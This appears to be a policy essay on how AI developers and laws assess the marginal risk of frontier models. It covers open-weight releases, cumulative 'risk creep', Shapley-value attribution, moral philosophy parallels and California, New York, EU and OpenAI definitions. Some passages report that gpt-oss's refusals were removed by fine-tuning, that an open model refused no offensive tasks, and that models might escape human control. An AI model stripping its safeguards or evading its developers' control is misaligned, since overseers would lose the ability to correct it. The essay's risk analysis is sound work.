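Wallace and colleagues give a less convincing reason for stressing the comparison with other models. They say they gave more weight than usual to the risk the model added because OpenAI could do little after publishing it. But being unable to intervene later is a reason for more caution about the total risk, including the part that other models share. They partly accept this in their closing discussion, where they warn that developers should also consider absolute risk, since a series of open releases could reach High or Critical levels without any one of them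 being a clear jump.

### Releases that nobody can recall

The strongest objection to judging an open release by its marginal risk is that the estimate has to hold for as long as people keep copies. Developers can ask hosting sites to remove the weights, but people who have already downloaded them can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once a developer has published a model's weights, controls can work only at certain chokepoints.

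Suppose a developer underestimates the risk of a model that will cause two extra serious incidents a year. If the model is closed and the developer notices after three months, the mistake causes half an incident on average. If the weights are public and people use the model for three years, it causes six, twelve times as many. In practice, the old model's contribution would shrink as attackers moved to better ones, but the overall risk would not necessarily fall if those were also open.

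Safeguards create a similar problem. OpenAI needed only modest additional training to remove gpt-oss's refusals, and some open-weight models rarely refuse to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, by the non-profit SaferAI. The model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive cyber or potentially dangerous biology tasks.

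Developers can try to remove a dangerous ability instead of training the model to refuse. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI measured its model's ability to write working cyberattacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Removal is more promising than refusal training because an attacker has to restore the ability rather than just bypass the refusals. But the results for gpt-oss suggest that mild measures may not be enough. OpenAI cut the amount of biological material in several training datasets by about half, and the model still did as well on biology as a similar model without the cut.

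A further objection is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The NTIA's third condition has this effect by design, since it counts only what a new model adds to the weights already available. A developer can therefore cite earlier releases as evidence that its own model adds little, and later developers can then cite that model.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 acknowledges the research and commercial benefits of open-weight models, particularly for people with fewer resources. It also warns that nobody can recall these models once released, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use them outside any monitored environment, which makes misuse harder to prevent or trace. It does not recommend for or against releasing weights. Its concerns apply to any open-weight model that is dangerous enough, regardless of how many similar models exist.

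### The case for openness

Supporters of open release reply that the same properties produce its benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an AI company. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, repeat an experiment years later, and test how easily safeguards fail. Companies often withdraw closed models, which can make earlier experiments impossible to reproduce.

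Open-weight models can also help defenders search their own code for flaws, including code they cannot share with an outside company. Kapoor and colleagues expected defenders to gain more than attackers because they have better access to their own systems. The Firefox result shows that this advantage has limits, but withholding weights would not remove the problem if attackers could get similar help from a closed model.

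The argument about power concerns who controls the technology rather than how many attacks occur. If only a few companies have capable models, they decide what everyone else may do with them. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million in computing, which far fewer organisations can afford than can adapt an existing model. They caution that open weights probably won't reduce concentration among chip makers and cloud providers. Even so, a rule against open release would strengthen the largest AI companies, and a calculation of misuse risk doesn't include that effect.

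These benefits are real, but supporters who count only the risk a new model adds should also count only the benefits it adds. If a model adds almost no danger because people can already download one just as good, it adds little benefit for the same reason. It may still be cheaper, better in a neglected language or more trustworthy than its rivals, and these are the benefits to weigh against its marginal risk. The NTIA's definition rightly treats risks and benefits alike.

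### How far open-weight models trail

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models range from about three months to most of a year, depending on what researchers measure.

| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
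| Epoch AI, 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, 16 October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched each open one. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was almost three months further behind.

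The gap in cybersecurity seems to be larger, though it has narrowed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Public tests can also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. A general index is therefore a poor guide to how soon a particular dangerous ability will become freely available.

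A short gap leaves little time to prepare. The laboratory trial of novices took about eight months from start to publication. With a gap of three or four months, an open-weight model could match the models in such a trial before the findings were published. The true gap is probably somewhat longer than these figures suggest, since companies may have reached the same level earlier with private models, but only the companies and any officials with early access can use that extra time.

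The developer of a closed model can argue that its safeguards will soon make little difference, because an open-weight model will offer the same help within months. The developer of the open-weight model can argue that its model adds little risk, because a closed model already offers that help. If both arguments are accepted, neither developer is held responsible for making the capability available without safeguards, even though the open release does this.

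When closed models have strong safeguards on a capability, the better baseline for an open release is what attackers can actually obtain from earlier open-weight models or by bypassing those safeguards. The first open-weight model to reach a dangerous level of that capability may therefore have a high marginal risk, even if closed models reached that level months before.

This could soon become a practical question in cybersecurity. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates Critical, in September 2026. If open-weight models continue to trail by four to seven months, one could match it between January and April 2027. The gap might widen, and developers might follow Moonshot in reducing such abilities before release. The first open-weight release at that level matters most, because once people had downloaded it, restricting later models of similar ability would prevent much less harm.

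## When small contributions add up

Open-weight releases raise the baseline for the models that follow, and so do closed models that stay on the market. A developer that judges each model only by what it adds can therefore approve many small increases in risk without ever deciding whether the total is acceptable. The objection has four steps:

1. Each new model adds only a little to the risk that already exists.
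2. A marginal-uplift test passes any model that adds only a little, so it passes each of these models.
3. The small additions make a large total.
4. Nobody would have approved that total as a single decision.

A test can thus work as intended on every model and still allow a total increase in risk that nobody would approve. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. The Frontier Model Forum, whose own members use such tests, calls it "risk creep" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, each model may look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

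The second step only describes the test, but the others could be false. How much a model adds depends on the baseline. Small additions may not make a large total if defences improve at the same time. People might also accept the total, because benefits add up too. A society could reasonably tolerate a higher risk of cyberattacks in return for much better medicine, but someone would first have to add up the risks and benefits.

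### Ten releases in a row

Suppose a serious attack has a 1% chance each year, and each new model multiplies that chance by 1.1. A model fails the test if it raises the risk to more than 1.5 times the baseline. After *n* releases, the risk is 1.1ⁿ times the original.

| Release | Risk per year | Against the previous release | Against the original risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 1.1 times: pass | 1.10 times: pass |
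| 4 | 1.46% | 1.1 times: pass | 1.46 times: pass |
| 5 | 1.61% | 1.1 times: pass | 1.61 times: fail |
| 10 | 2.59% | 1.1 times: pass | 2.59 times: fail |

Every release passes against a rolling baseline, even though the risk after ten is 2.6 times the original, while the fifth release fails against a fixed baseline. The rolling test does not limit the total risk. If each model multiplied the risk by 1.4, all ten would still pass, and the risk would be almost 29 times the original.

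The essay *marginal risk is bs*, on the online forum LessWrong, points out that a developer can also pass a rolling test by splitting the same increase in risk across more releases. A model that multiplies the risk by 1.6 would fail. If the developer first releases an intermediate version that multiplies it by 1.3, the final model multiplies it by only a further 1.23, and both pass. This can happen without bad faith, since companies release intermediate versions for ordinary commercial reasons.

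According to the essay, the number of developers also matters as much as the size of each step. If every model multiplied the risk by 1.1, one company releasing four models a year would multiply it by 1.46, and ten such companies would multiply it by 45. The figure for ten companies is surely too high, because the tenth company's models would mostly repeat what the other nine already offered. But a limit on each model's increase clearly permits more total risk as more companies release models.

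Increases this small are also almost impossible to measure. Even the laboratory trial of novices could not rule out that AI more than doubled their chances of success. Ten trials of that size, each comparing a new model with the previous one, could all find no significant uplift while the risk rose 2.6 times. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline would make the increase easier to detect, because the effect would be larger.

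In this example, the increases grow from 0.10 percentage points for the first release to 0.24 for the tenth, and they add up to the full 1.59-point rise in risk. Anyone who kept a running total would see the problem, which comes from treating each small increase as zero.

### Two models at once

A running total can't help when the measured increases really are zero. Suppose the risk is 1% with neither of two models and 3% with one or both.

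what A adds if B is available = 3% − 3% = 0

what B adds if A is available = 3% − 3% = 0

what A and B add together = 3% − 1% = 2 percentage points

Each model suffices for an attack and neither is necessary, so nobody accounts for the two points.

The example assumes that the models are perfect substitutes. According to Williams and colleagues, this holds for misuse only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, since one model may be strong where the other is weak.

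Other harms do not follow this pattern at all. If two chatbots give dangerous health advice, each harms its own users, and the second does about as much damage as the first. If each model by itself would add two points to the risk, the possibilities are:

| Relation between the models | Both together add | The second adds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 2 points | Nothing |
| Separate harms | About 4 points | About 2 points |
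| More dangerous in combination | More than 4 points | More than 2 points |

It is harder to tell whether small contributions to the risk of losing control add up. Williams and colleagues suggest that if one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human direction, two such models could double the chance. That is right if their faults are independent. But *marginal risk is bs* notes that developers use similar methods, so a fault in one model makes the same fault more likely in the other, and the second model then adds less than one percentage point.

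A commenter on that essay gave an extreme example of how little a late entrant may add. In it, each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone and, if it does, only a 10% chance of having made that AI safe. The first to succeed determines what happens. The chance of catastrophe is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two, and 89.3% with three. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, although its project is as reckless as the others.

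### Dividing the increase

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a way to divide a joint effect among its contributors. Each contributor's share is the average amount it adds on arrival, taken over every order in which the contributors could arrive.

| Order of release | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2 points | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 2 points |
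| Average | 1 point | 1 point |

For two models, the formula is:

share of A = ½ × [risk(A) − risk(neither)] + ½ × [risk(A and B) − risk(B)]

= ½ × (3 − 1) + ½ × (3 − 3) = 1 percentage point

The shares always add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, and a contributor that never adds anything gets none. In the commenter's example, each of the three developers gets almost 30 points, rather than the three points the last one adds.

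With this division, neither developer can report a contribution of zero just because the other's model exists. The division also avoids double counting, whereas comparing each model with a world without either would attribute two points to A and two to B, or four in all.

The Shapley share does not settle what a developer should do. A's share is one point, but withholding A while B stays available would prevent nothing. Parfit (1984) described the same mistake in *Reasons and Persons*. Four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and four others are already willing. If you join them, your equal share of the rescue is twenty lives. If you go elsewhere, you can save ten people who would otherwise die. Your share is larger if you join, but the miners would be rescued without you and the ten people would die. A developer that chose its precautions by its Shapley share could likewise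 put effort into precautions that achieve nothing.

The shares also depend on who counts as a contributor. If the attacker is included, and neither model does any harm without the attacker, the attacker's share is 1⅓ points and each developer's falls to a third of a point. Each share also shrinks as the number of equivalent models grows. With twenty models and only the developers counted, each developer's share of the two points is 0.1, so a test that approved any model whose developer's share was below half a point would approve all twenty.

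Equal shares also do not imply equal blame, since one developer may have ignored warnings that the other never received. Shapley shares seem better suited to dividing costs, such as those of monitoring or compensating victims, than to deciding which models to release.

### Acts that seem to make no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) treated "if I don't do it, someone else will" as one of several arguments from the insignificance of a single act. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. On the first raid, each bandit takes one bowl, and the villagers go hungry. On the next, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them.

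Glover thought it absurd to excuse the bandits because they used the second method. His Principle of Divisibility says that when a harm is a matter of degree, an act can do a fraction of it, even a fraction too small to notice. He treated cases with an absolute threshold differently. In an election, for example, votes change nothing if they fall short of the winning number. The ten releases resemble the theft of the beans, while an attack that fails unless the attacker completes every step is closer to the election.

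Parfit dealt with equivalent contributions more directly, using a case in which two people shoot a man at the same time and either shot alone would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither shooter made the outcome worse. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm. He limited the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the AI case, the group would contain A and B but not a third company whose model was no use to the attacker.

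Parfit's case of the Harmless Torturers resembles Glover's bandits. A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the electric current running through a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of a single press, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit thought that each torturer acts wrongly, and he listed ignoring tiny or imperceptible effects among five mistakes in "moral mathematics".

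#### Expected effects

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) tried to condemn such acts without appealing to groups or shares. Kagan imagined thousands of factories whose pollution spreads so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any factory. He argued that dividing the total harm equally among the owners would not help, because an owner's share does not measure the difference that owner's pollution made.

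Kagan's answer is that somewhere in the series an act must make a difference, and nobody knows which. Suppose that a shop orders another *T* chickens after every *T* sales. A customer has a 1 in *T* chance of triggering an order, so the expected effect is:

(1 ÷ *T*) × *T* = 1 chicken

The same calculation works for AI models. Suppose that one of ten successive improvements will enable an attack that kills 10,000 people, and nobody can tell which. Each improvement then has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, even though nine will be harmless. On this view, the problem with the ten releases comes from the rule that small increases don't count, rather than from the concept of marginal risk. A developer that calculated marginal risk as expected harm and weighed it against the benefits would count every increase.

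Critics such as Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, doubt that the average is always the right estimate of expected consequences. One reason is that supply chains have slack, so a customer may have good grounds to think that one purchase is nowhere near the point that triggers a change. A developer could similarly have evidence that attackers still lack essential materials and that its next model will not be decisive. Such evidence would justify a lower estimate, but a developer that does not know where the threshold is cannot assume that it is far away.

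In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Nefsky argued that in some cases there may be no exact point at which the outcome becomes worse, and so no act that could trigger the change. In a later survey, discussed in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), she divides the supposed effects of individual acts into extremely small chances of making a large difference and chances of making a very small difference, and is sceptical about relying on either. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post, defends Kagan's side by arguing that such cases are always misdescribed, because either many acts each do a little harm or a few do a great deal, and the expected harm is much the same.

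The defence of Kagan seems right for the risk of an attack, because a rise from 1% to 1.1% makes things slightly worse whether or not anyone can detect it. Nefsky's objection is more troubling for gradual harms, such as a loss of trust in elections, where there may be no fact about which AI-written article made the difference.

A framework limited to sudden catastrophes is also likely to leave out these harms. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive takeover by AI with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which smaller disruptions to security, the economy and politics weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. The effects would then add up across different kinds of harm as well as across models. Even a perfect running total for each threat scenario could miss this, because no single scenario includes all the disruptions that lead to the collapse.

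### A small share of global emissions

*Massachusetts v. EPA* is a close legal parallel from climate policy. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court (2007) considered whether Massachusetts could sue the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The EPA argued that its refusal contributed too little to the state's injuries, and that growing emissions in countries such as China and India would probably cancel out any American reduction.

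The Court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that if a step could not be challenged because it was small, most lawsuits over regulation would fail, since agencies rarely solve large problems all at once. American transport produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, which the Court called a "meaningful contribution". It also said that cutting American emissions would slow the global increase "no matter what happens elsewhere".

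The ruling decided whether Massachusetts could bring the case. It did not settle how large a contribution must be before EPA has to regulate it, and that question is now in dispute. In February 2026, EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger the public, along with the standards based on it. EPA mainly argued that it lacked legal authority, but its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) also calls the standards futile because they cannot have any "material impact" on global climate change.

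The EPA estimated that eliminating all emissions from American vehicles would reduce warming by only about 0.037°C by 2100. Columbia Law School's *Responding to EPA's Claim that U.S. Motor Vehicle Emissions* (2026) replies that those vehicles cause roughly $415 billion of climate damage a year, and that by the agency's reasoning almost no source of emissions anywhere would be material. A legal challenge to the repeal was still pending on 19 November, according to Jones's *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (2026).

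Both figures describe the same emissions, but only the second makes them sound important. A developer can similarly make an AI model's contribution look negligible by stating it as a fraction of a very large total.

The parallel is limited because a tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming no matter who else is emitting, while a second AI model may add nothing if it offers attackers only what they already have. The Court's reasoning therefore applies to the ten releases and to chatbots that each harm their own users, but much less to two models that are perfect substitutes.

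### Three replies

A company should count the risk added by all of its own models, even though it does not control other developers' models, as defenders of the marginal test can point out. Several of the ten releases may be its own, and it can compare its latest model with the world before its first one. *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The existence of another equally careless laboratory would not make this acceptable, since each adds its own chance of an outbreak.

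Another reply is that refusing to release a model achieves nothing if others will release theirs. This is correct when others are certain to release an equivalent model. *when is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a philosophical blog post, says that there is no point in trying to cooperate with people determined to cause the harm anyway, and that the fault lies with them.

Companies are rarely so certain. If B's developer has a 90% chance of releasing its model whether or not A is released, withholding A reduces the expected risk by 10% of two points, or 0.2 points. The reduction is greater if withholding A makes B's developer less likely to release its model.

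According to the blog post, inefficacy becomes a serious problem for a moral theory when people who all follow the theory together produce a result that is bad by its own standards. The marginal test has this weakness, because two developers will both pass if each expects the other to release, but both could fail if each expects the other to hold back. The same test can therefore lead to a risk of either 3% or 1%, depending on those expectations.

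An agreement could produce the better result. Parfit discusses promises that bind each person only if everyone else makes the same promise, and notes that unanimity is hard to reach in large groups. There are only about three to ten frontier developers, so agreement should be easier among them than among millions of drivers. But a company may still break the agreement if it profits from doing so, which is why Parfit also considers political solutions, such as penalties.

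The best defense of marginal-uplift tests is that a framework exists to set priorities, and it makes sense to examine a model last if it adds almost no risk. This justifies a lighter test for that model as long as somebody else is monitoring the total risk, but it does not show that the total risk is acceptable.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and only light measures for those well below them. Suppose the best closed model is the tenth release in the series and an open-weight model matches the sixth. The open-weight model would count as well below the best closed one, even though the risk at the sixth release is 1.77 times the original and the fifth release had already failed the fixed test. Setting priorities by distance from the frontier therefore also requires a minimum level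 of testing for any model that is dangerous in absolute terms.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a fixed baseline, which OpenAI and Anthropic already use for some thresholds. It stops the series at the fifth release. It also catches the two equivalent models, because each triples the risk compared with a world that has neither. It misses a pair of models that are harmless separately but dangerous together, since each would pass by itself.

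*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends something close to this remedy for open-weight models. It warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk, and says that decisions on open releases must not depend on comparisons with earlier open releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends only that developers state which kind of baseline they use and disclose more about what affects the risk.

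The Frontier Model Forum warns that a company that keeps to a fixed baseline may fall behind competitors that don't. A fixed baseline can also be unfair. The fifth release raises the risk by the same 10% as each of the first four, but only its developer has to stop or add safeguards. Stopping the fifth release still leaves the risk at 1.46 times the original, because the first four models remain available.

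A cumulative risk budget would make the sharing explicit. If the total could rise by no more than 0.5 percentage points, the first four releases would use up 0.46 points. The fifth would need another 0.15, so its developer would have to reduce that risk or persuade others to reduce theirs. The budget would be hard to allocate. Allocating it in order of release would give companies a reason to release sooner, while equal allowances would favour companies with little to release.

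*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget for a single AI system. It defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from the system's behaviour, divides that risk among the system's components, sets an acceptable limit for each, and keeps updating the estimates while the system is in use. An industry-wide version would set limits for companies instead of components. This would be much harder to run because rival companies do not share their data. Their models may also be substitutes for one another, in which case the individual risks would not simply add up.

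A limit on how fast risk can increase would be easier to apply than a budget. *marginal risk is bs* mentions the idea, though its author had not seen anybody propose it. Such a limit would remove the advantage of taking smaller steps, and if it covered all developers together, the number of companies would no longer matter. But it would only slow the rise. At 10% a year, the risk would still double in a little over seven years.

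Each of these remedies works better if somebody assesses the industry as a whole. Williams and colleagues think a gradual rise in risk is especially likely to go unnoticed without a regulator or other body that monitors the total. Such a body could compare all available models with one fixed baseline, test them in combination, and publish the result. It could recognise an increase without first deciding which company caused it.

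The Frontier Model Forum favours more consistent practice across the industry. One option it describes is for developers to keep their safety standards at least as strict as the current ecosystem's and to share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. That would discourage a company from setting weaker standards than its rivals, but if the whole industry became less careful, every company could still meet the requirement.

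*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* also recommends that developers be ready to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. This is the hardest part because it means changing or withdrawing models that have already passed their tests, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. An assessor therefore has to act before total risk reaches the limit, and needs the power to demand changes from companies whose own models added very little risk.

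## How laws define AI's contribution to harm

An assessor would need legal powers to demand changes from companies whose own models add little risk. Legislators have not granted such powers. California and New York mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report what they find, while the European Union also requires developers to reduce severe risks. None of these laws includes a "net new" criterion, but the two American laws exclude risks from information that is already public. This exclusion is a narrower form of the argument that AI should not be blamed for information people can find in a library.

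### California's "materially contribute"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is foreseeable and material.
- It is a risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage.
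- The harm comes from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 does not define "materially contribute". On an ordinary reading, the model's help must be more than trivial, but the harm need not depend on it. This standard is close to Meta's "material factor" and far from Meta's older "uniquely enables". The law's definition of catastrophic risk also specifies no baseline, and its phrase "expert-level assistance" compares the model with an expert rather than with the help a user could get elsewhere.

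The definition therefore covers risk that a marginal-risk test would exclude. In the earlier example of two equivalent models, the chance of an attack is 5% a year, but each model has a marginal risk of zero. If attackers are equally likely to use either model, each has roughly a 2.5% chance a year of contributing to an attack. Under the definition, neither developer could leave this risk out of its assessment on the grounds that the other's model is available.

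A court might read the phrase more strictly. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which explains an earlier California bill, predicted that judges applying that bill's similar phrase "materially enabled" would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. That reading would bring back the problem with equivalent models, but it seems less likely for SB 53 because "contribute" does not normally imply necessity.

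In other respects, SB 53 is narrower than the companies' frameworks. Its definition covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so it does not cover a model that helps a human hacker shut down a hospital network. OpenAI and Meta test for that kind of help.

Automated fraud can count as theft by false pretense, but only if a single incident costs more than $1 billion. A July 2025 draft also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. That wording would have suited scams much better, since their losses build up over thousands of victims. The draft's casualty threshold was 100 people, which is higher than the final law's.

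SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its thresholds, follow its own framework and summarise its assessments when it releases a model, but it sets no limit on risk. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore determines what a developer must examine and disclose, not whether it may release the model.

### From a marginal test to a public-information exclusion

The exclusion for public information began as a much broader marginal-uplift test in SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

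The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, describes the bill's original wording, which applied to a model's capability to enable such harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without access to "a covered model", meaning one above the bill's size threshold. The comparison was with having no covered model from any developer, so a developer could not have defended its model by pointing to an equally dangerous rival of the same size.

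In June, an Assembly committee replaced this test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gives the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. Under the old test, the bill might not have covered the robot, because its creator could just as easily have stabbed people with a knife. The example is a little strained, since a creator who did not want to stab anyone would not have done so. But it shows how a comparison meant for information could also exclude harm that a machine causes on its own.

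Wiener and the bill's sponsors wanted to exempt only information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee wrote an exclusion for that. Legislators then revised it twice.

| Version | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, spring 2024 | Harms that would not be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Harms from information that is otherwise publicly accessible |
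| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | Harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model |
| SB 53, 2025 | Risks from information that is public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model |

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts, whose recommendations shaped SB 53. Legislators added the exclusion late in the new bill's development. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists it among several changes made "to address opposition concerns".

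Changes in wording since 2024 may widen the exclusion for public information in one respect and narrow it in another. *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on LessWrong, pointed out that a developer could still have been liable under SB 1047 for public information that an "ordinary person" could not have obtained. SB 53 has no such condition, so a paper that only a specialist would find may now count as public. But its phrase "substantially similar form" narrows the exclusion, because scattered facts are not in the same form as finished instructions.

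The change from "covered model" to "foundation model" also narrows the exclusion for publicly available information. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) generally applied to models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, about ten times as many as the leading models of the time. GPT-4 fell below that threshold, so the developer of a covered model could have cited GPT-4's answers as a public source. Under SB 53, no general-purpose AI model of any size counts as a source. The baseline is a world without such models, but it changes as people add information to the web.

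### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including "materially contribute" and the exclusion for public information. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the effective date as 1 January 2027.

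An earlier, narrower version of the bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If a model raises the annual chance of an attack from 0.1% to 5%, an attack is still improbable, but the risk could well be foreseeable and material. The new wording therefore suits rare catastrophes better.

This improvement was partly a by-product of political bargaining. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the governor threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law. The compromise replaced much of the bill's text.

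New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. This right could help a company in court after a disaster, but it does not let the company leave the risk out of its assessments beforehand.

### Whether the European definition is a novelty test

The EU AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk" partly as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the European market and be able to spread at scale.

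The phrase "specific to" seems to require that the risk come from what advanced models can do, rather than that the harm be new. Read strictly, it would be a novelty test that excludes any risk that exists without advanced AI, such as ordinary propaganda or known poisons. But the Act's introductory text gives lower barriers to developing chemical and biological weapons as an example of systemic risk. Those weapons are old, but AI changes who can make them.

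The comparison is with weaker AI models as much as with a world without AI. A developer whose model only equals the best on the market is still covered, because the definition includes capabilities that "match" those of the leading models. But a risk could become less specific to the frontier as the frontier advances. If every cheap model could help with a known poison, a developer might argue that the risk no longer came from high-impact capabilities.

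The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice largely prevents this argument by naming four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

A signatory must assess the risk of manipulation even though propaganda existed long before AI. After the assessment, it can still conclude that its own model adds little to that risk.

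### One company with two frameworks

These legal definitions can change what a developer covers. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, and this framework is broader than the company's Preparedness Framework.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident |
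| Persuasion or manipulation | Left out | Included, with an "exploratory" tier |
| Loss of control | AI self-improvement tracked; autonomous replication only studied | Included, with mostly exploratory tiers |

If "thousands" of deaths means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" in damage means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times the legal one for deaths and 200 times the legal one for damage. A cyberattack that caused $20 billion of damage would far exceed the legal threshold for damage but fall short of OpenAI's.

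California's threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so an incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would qualify. OpenAI's similar figure covers only deaths, although the company presents it as an example rather than a complete definition.

The European code probably brought manipulation into the legal framework. California's definition would cover an influence operation only if the operation also involved something on the state's list, such as extortion or a cyberattack. OpenAI's four risk categories are the same as the European code's.

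The commitment on manipulation is very tentative. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the other three categories but none for manipulation, and it warns that the manipulation tier "may be substantially changed". It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other categories but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. The framework does not specify how persuasive a model would have to be before OpenAI responded.

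OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release may address manipulation better than testing it beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, since a single message may look harmless and the pattern appears only across many accounts. But monitoring would not help with an open-weight release, and it reveals little about a model's persuasive power until people start using the model.

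### A published toxin recipe

One case shows how the texts differ. Suppose a scientific journal published the recipe for a toxin decades ago. The best textbook enables 2% of novices to make it, while a new model that explains each step, answers questions and diagnoses mistakes enables 20% to do so. Releasing the toxin would kill 60 people.

| Text | Is the risk covered? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
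| SB 1047, spring 2024 | Probably | Success is ten times as likely with the model, though 60 deaths must count as "mass casualties" |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Probably not | The recipe is public |
| SB 1047, as passed | Unclear | Whether an ordinary person could reasonably get the same information |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Probably | The model's explanations are not public in a similar form |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Every signatory must assess chemical and biological risks |
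| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, probably at Tier 2 | Novices do much better than with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Only indirectly | 60 deaths are too few, but the same ability may help with deadlier agents |
| Meta, 2026 | Probably | The model is a material factor, if Meta considers the outcome catastrophic |

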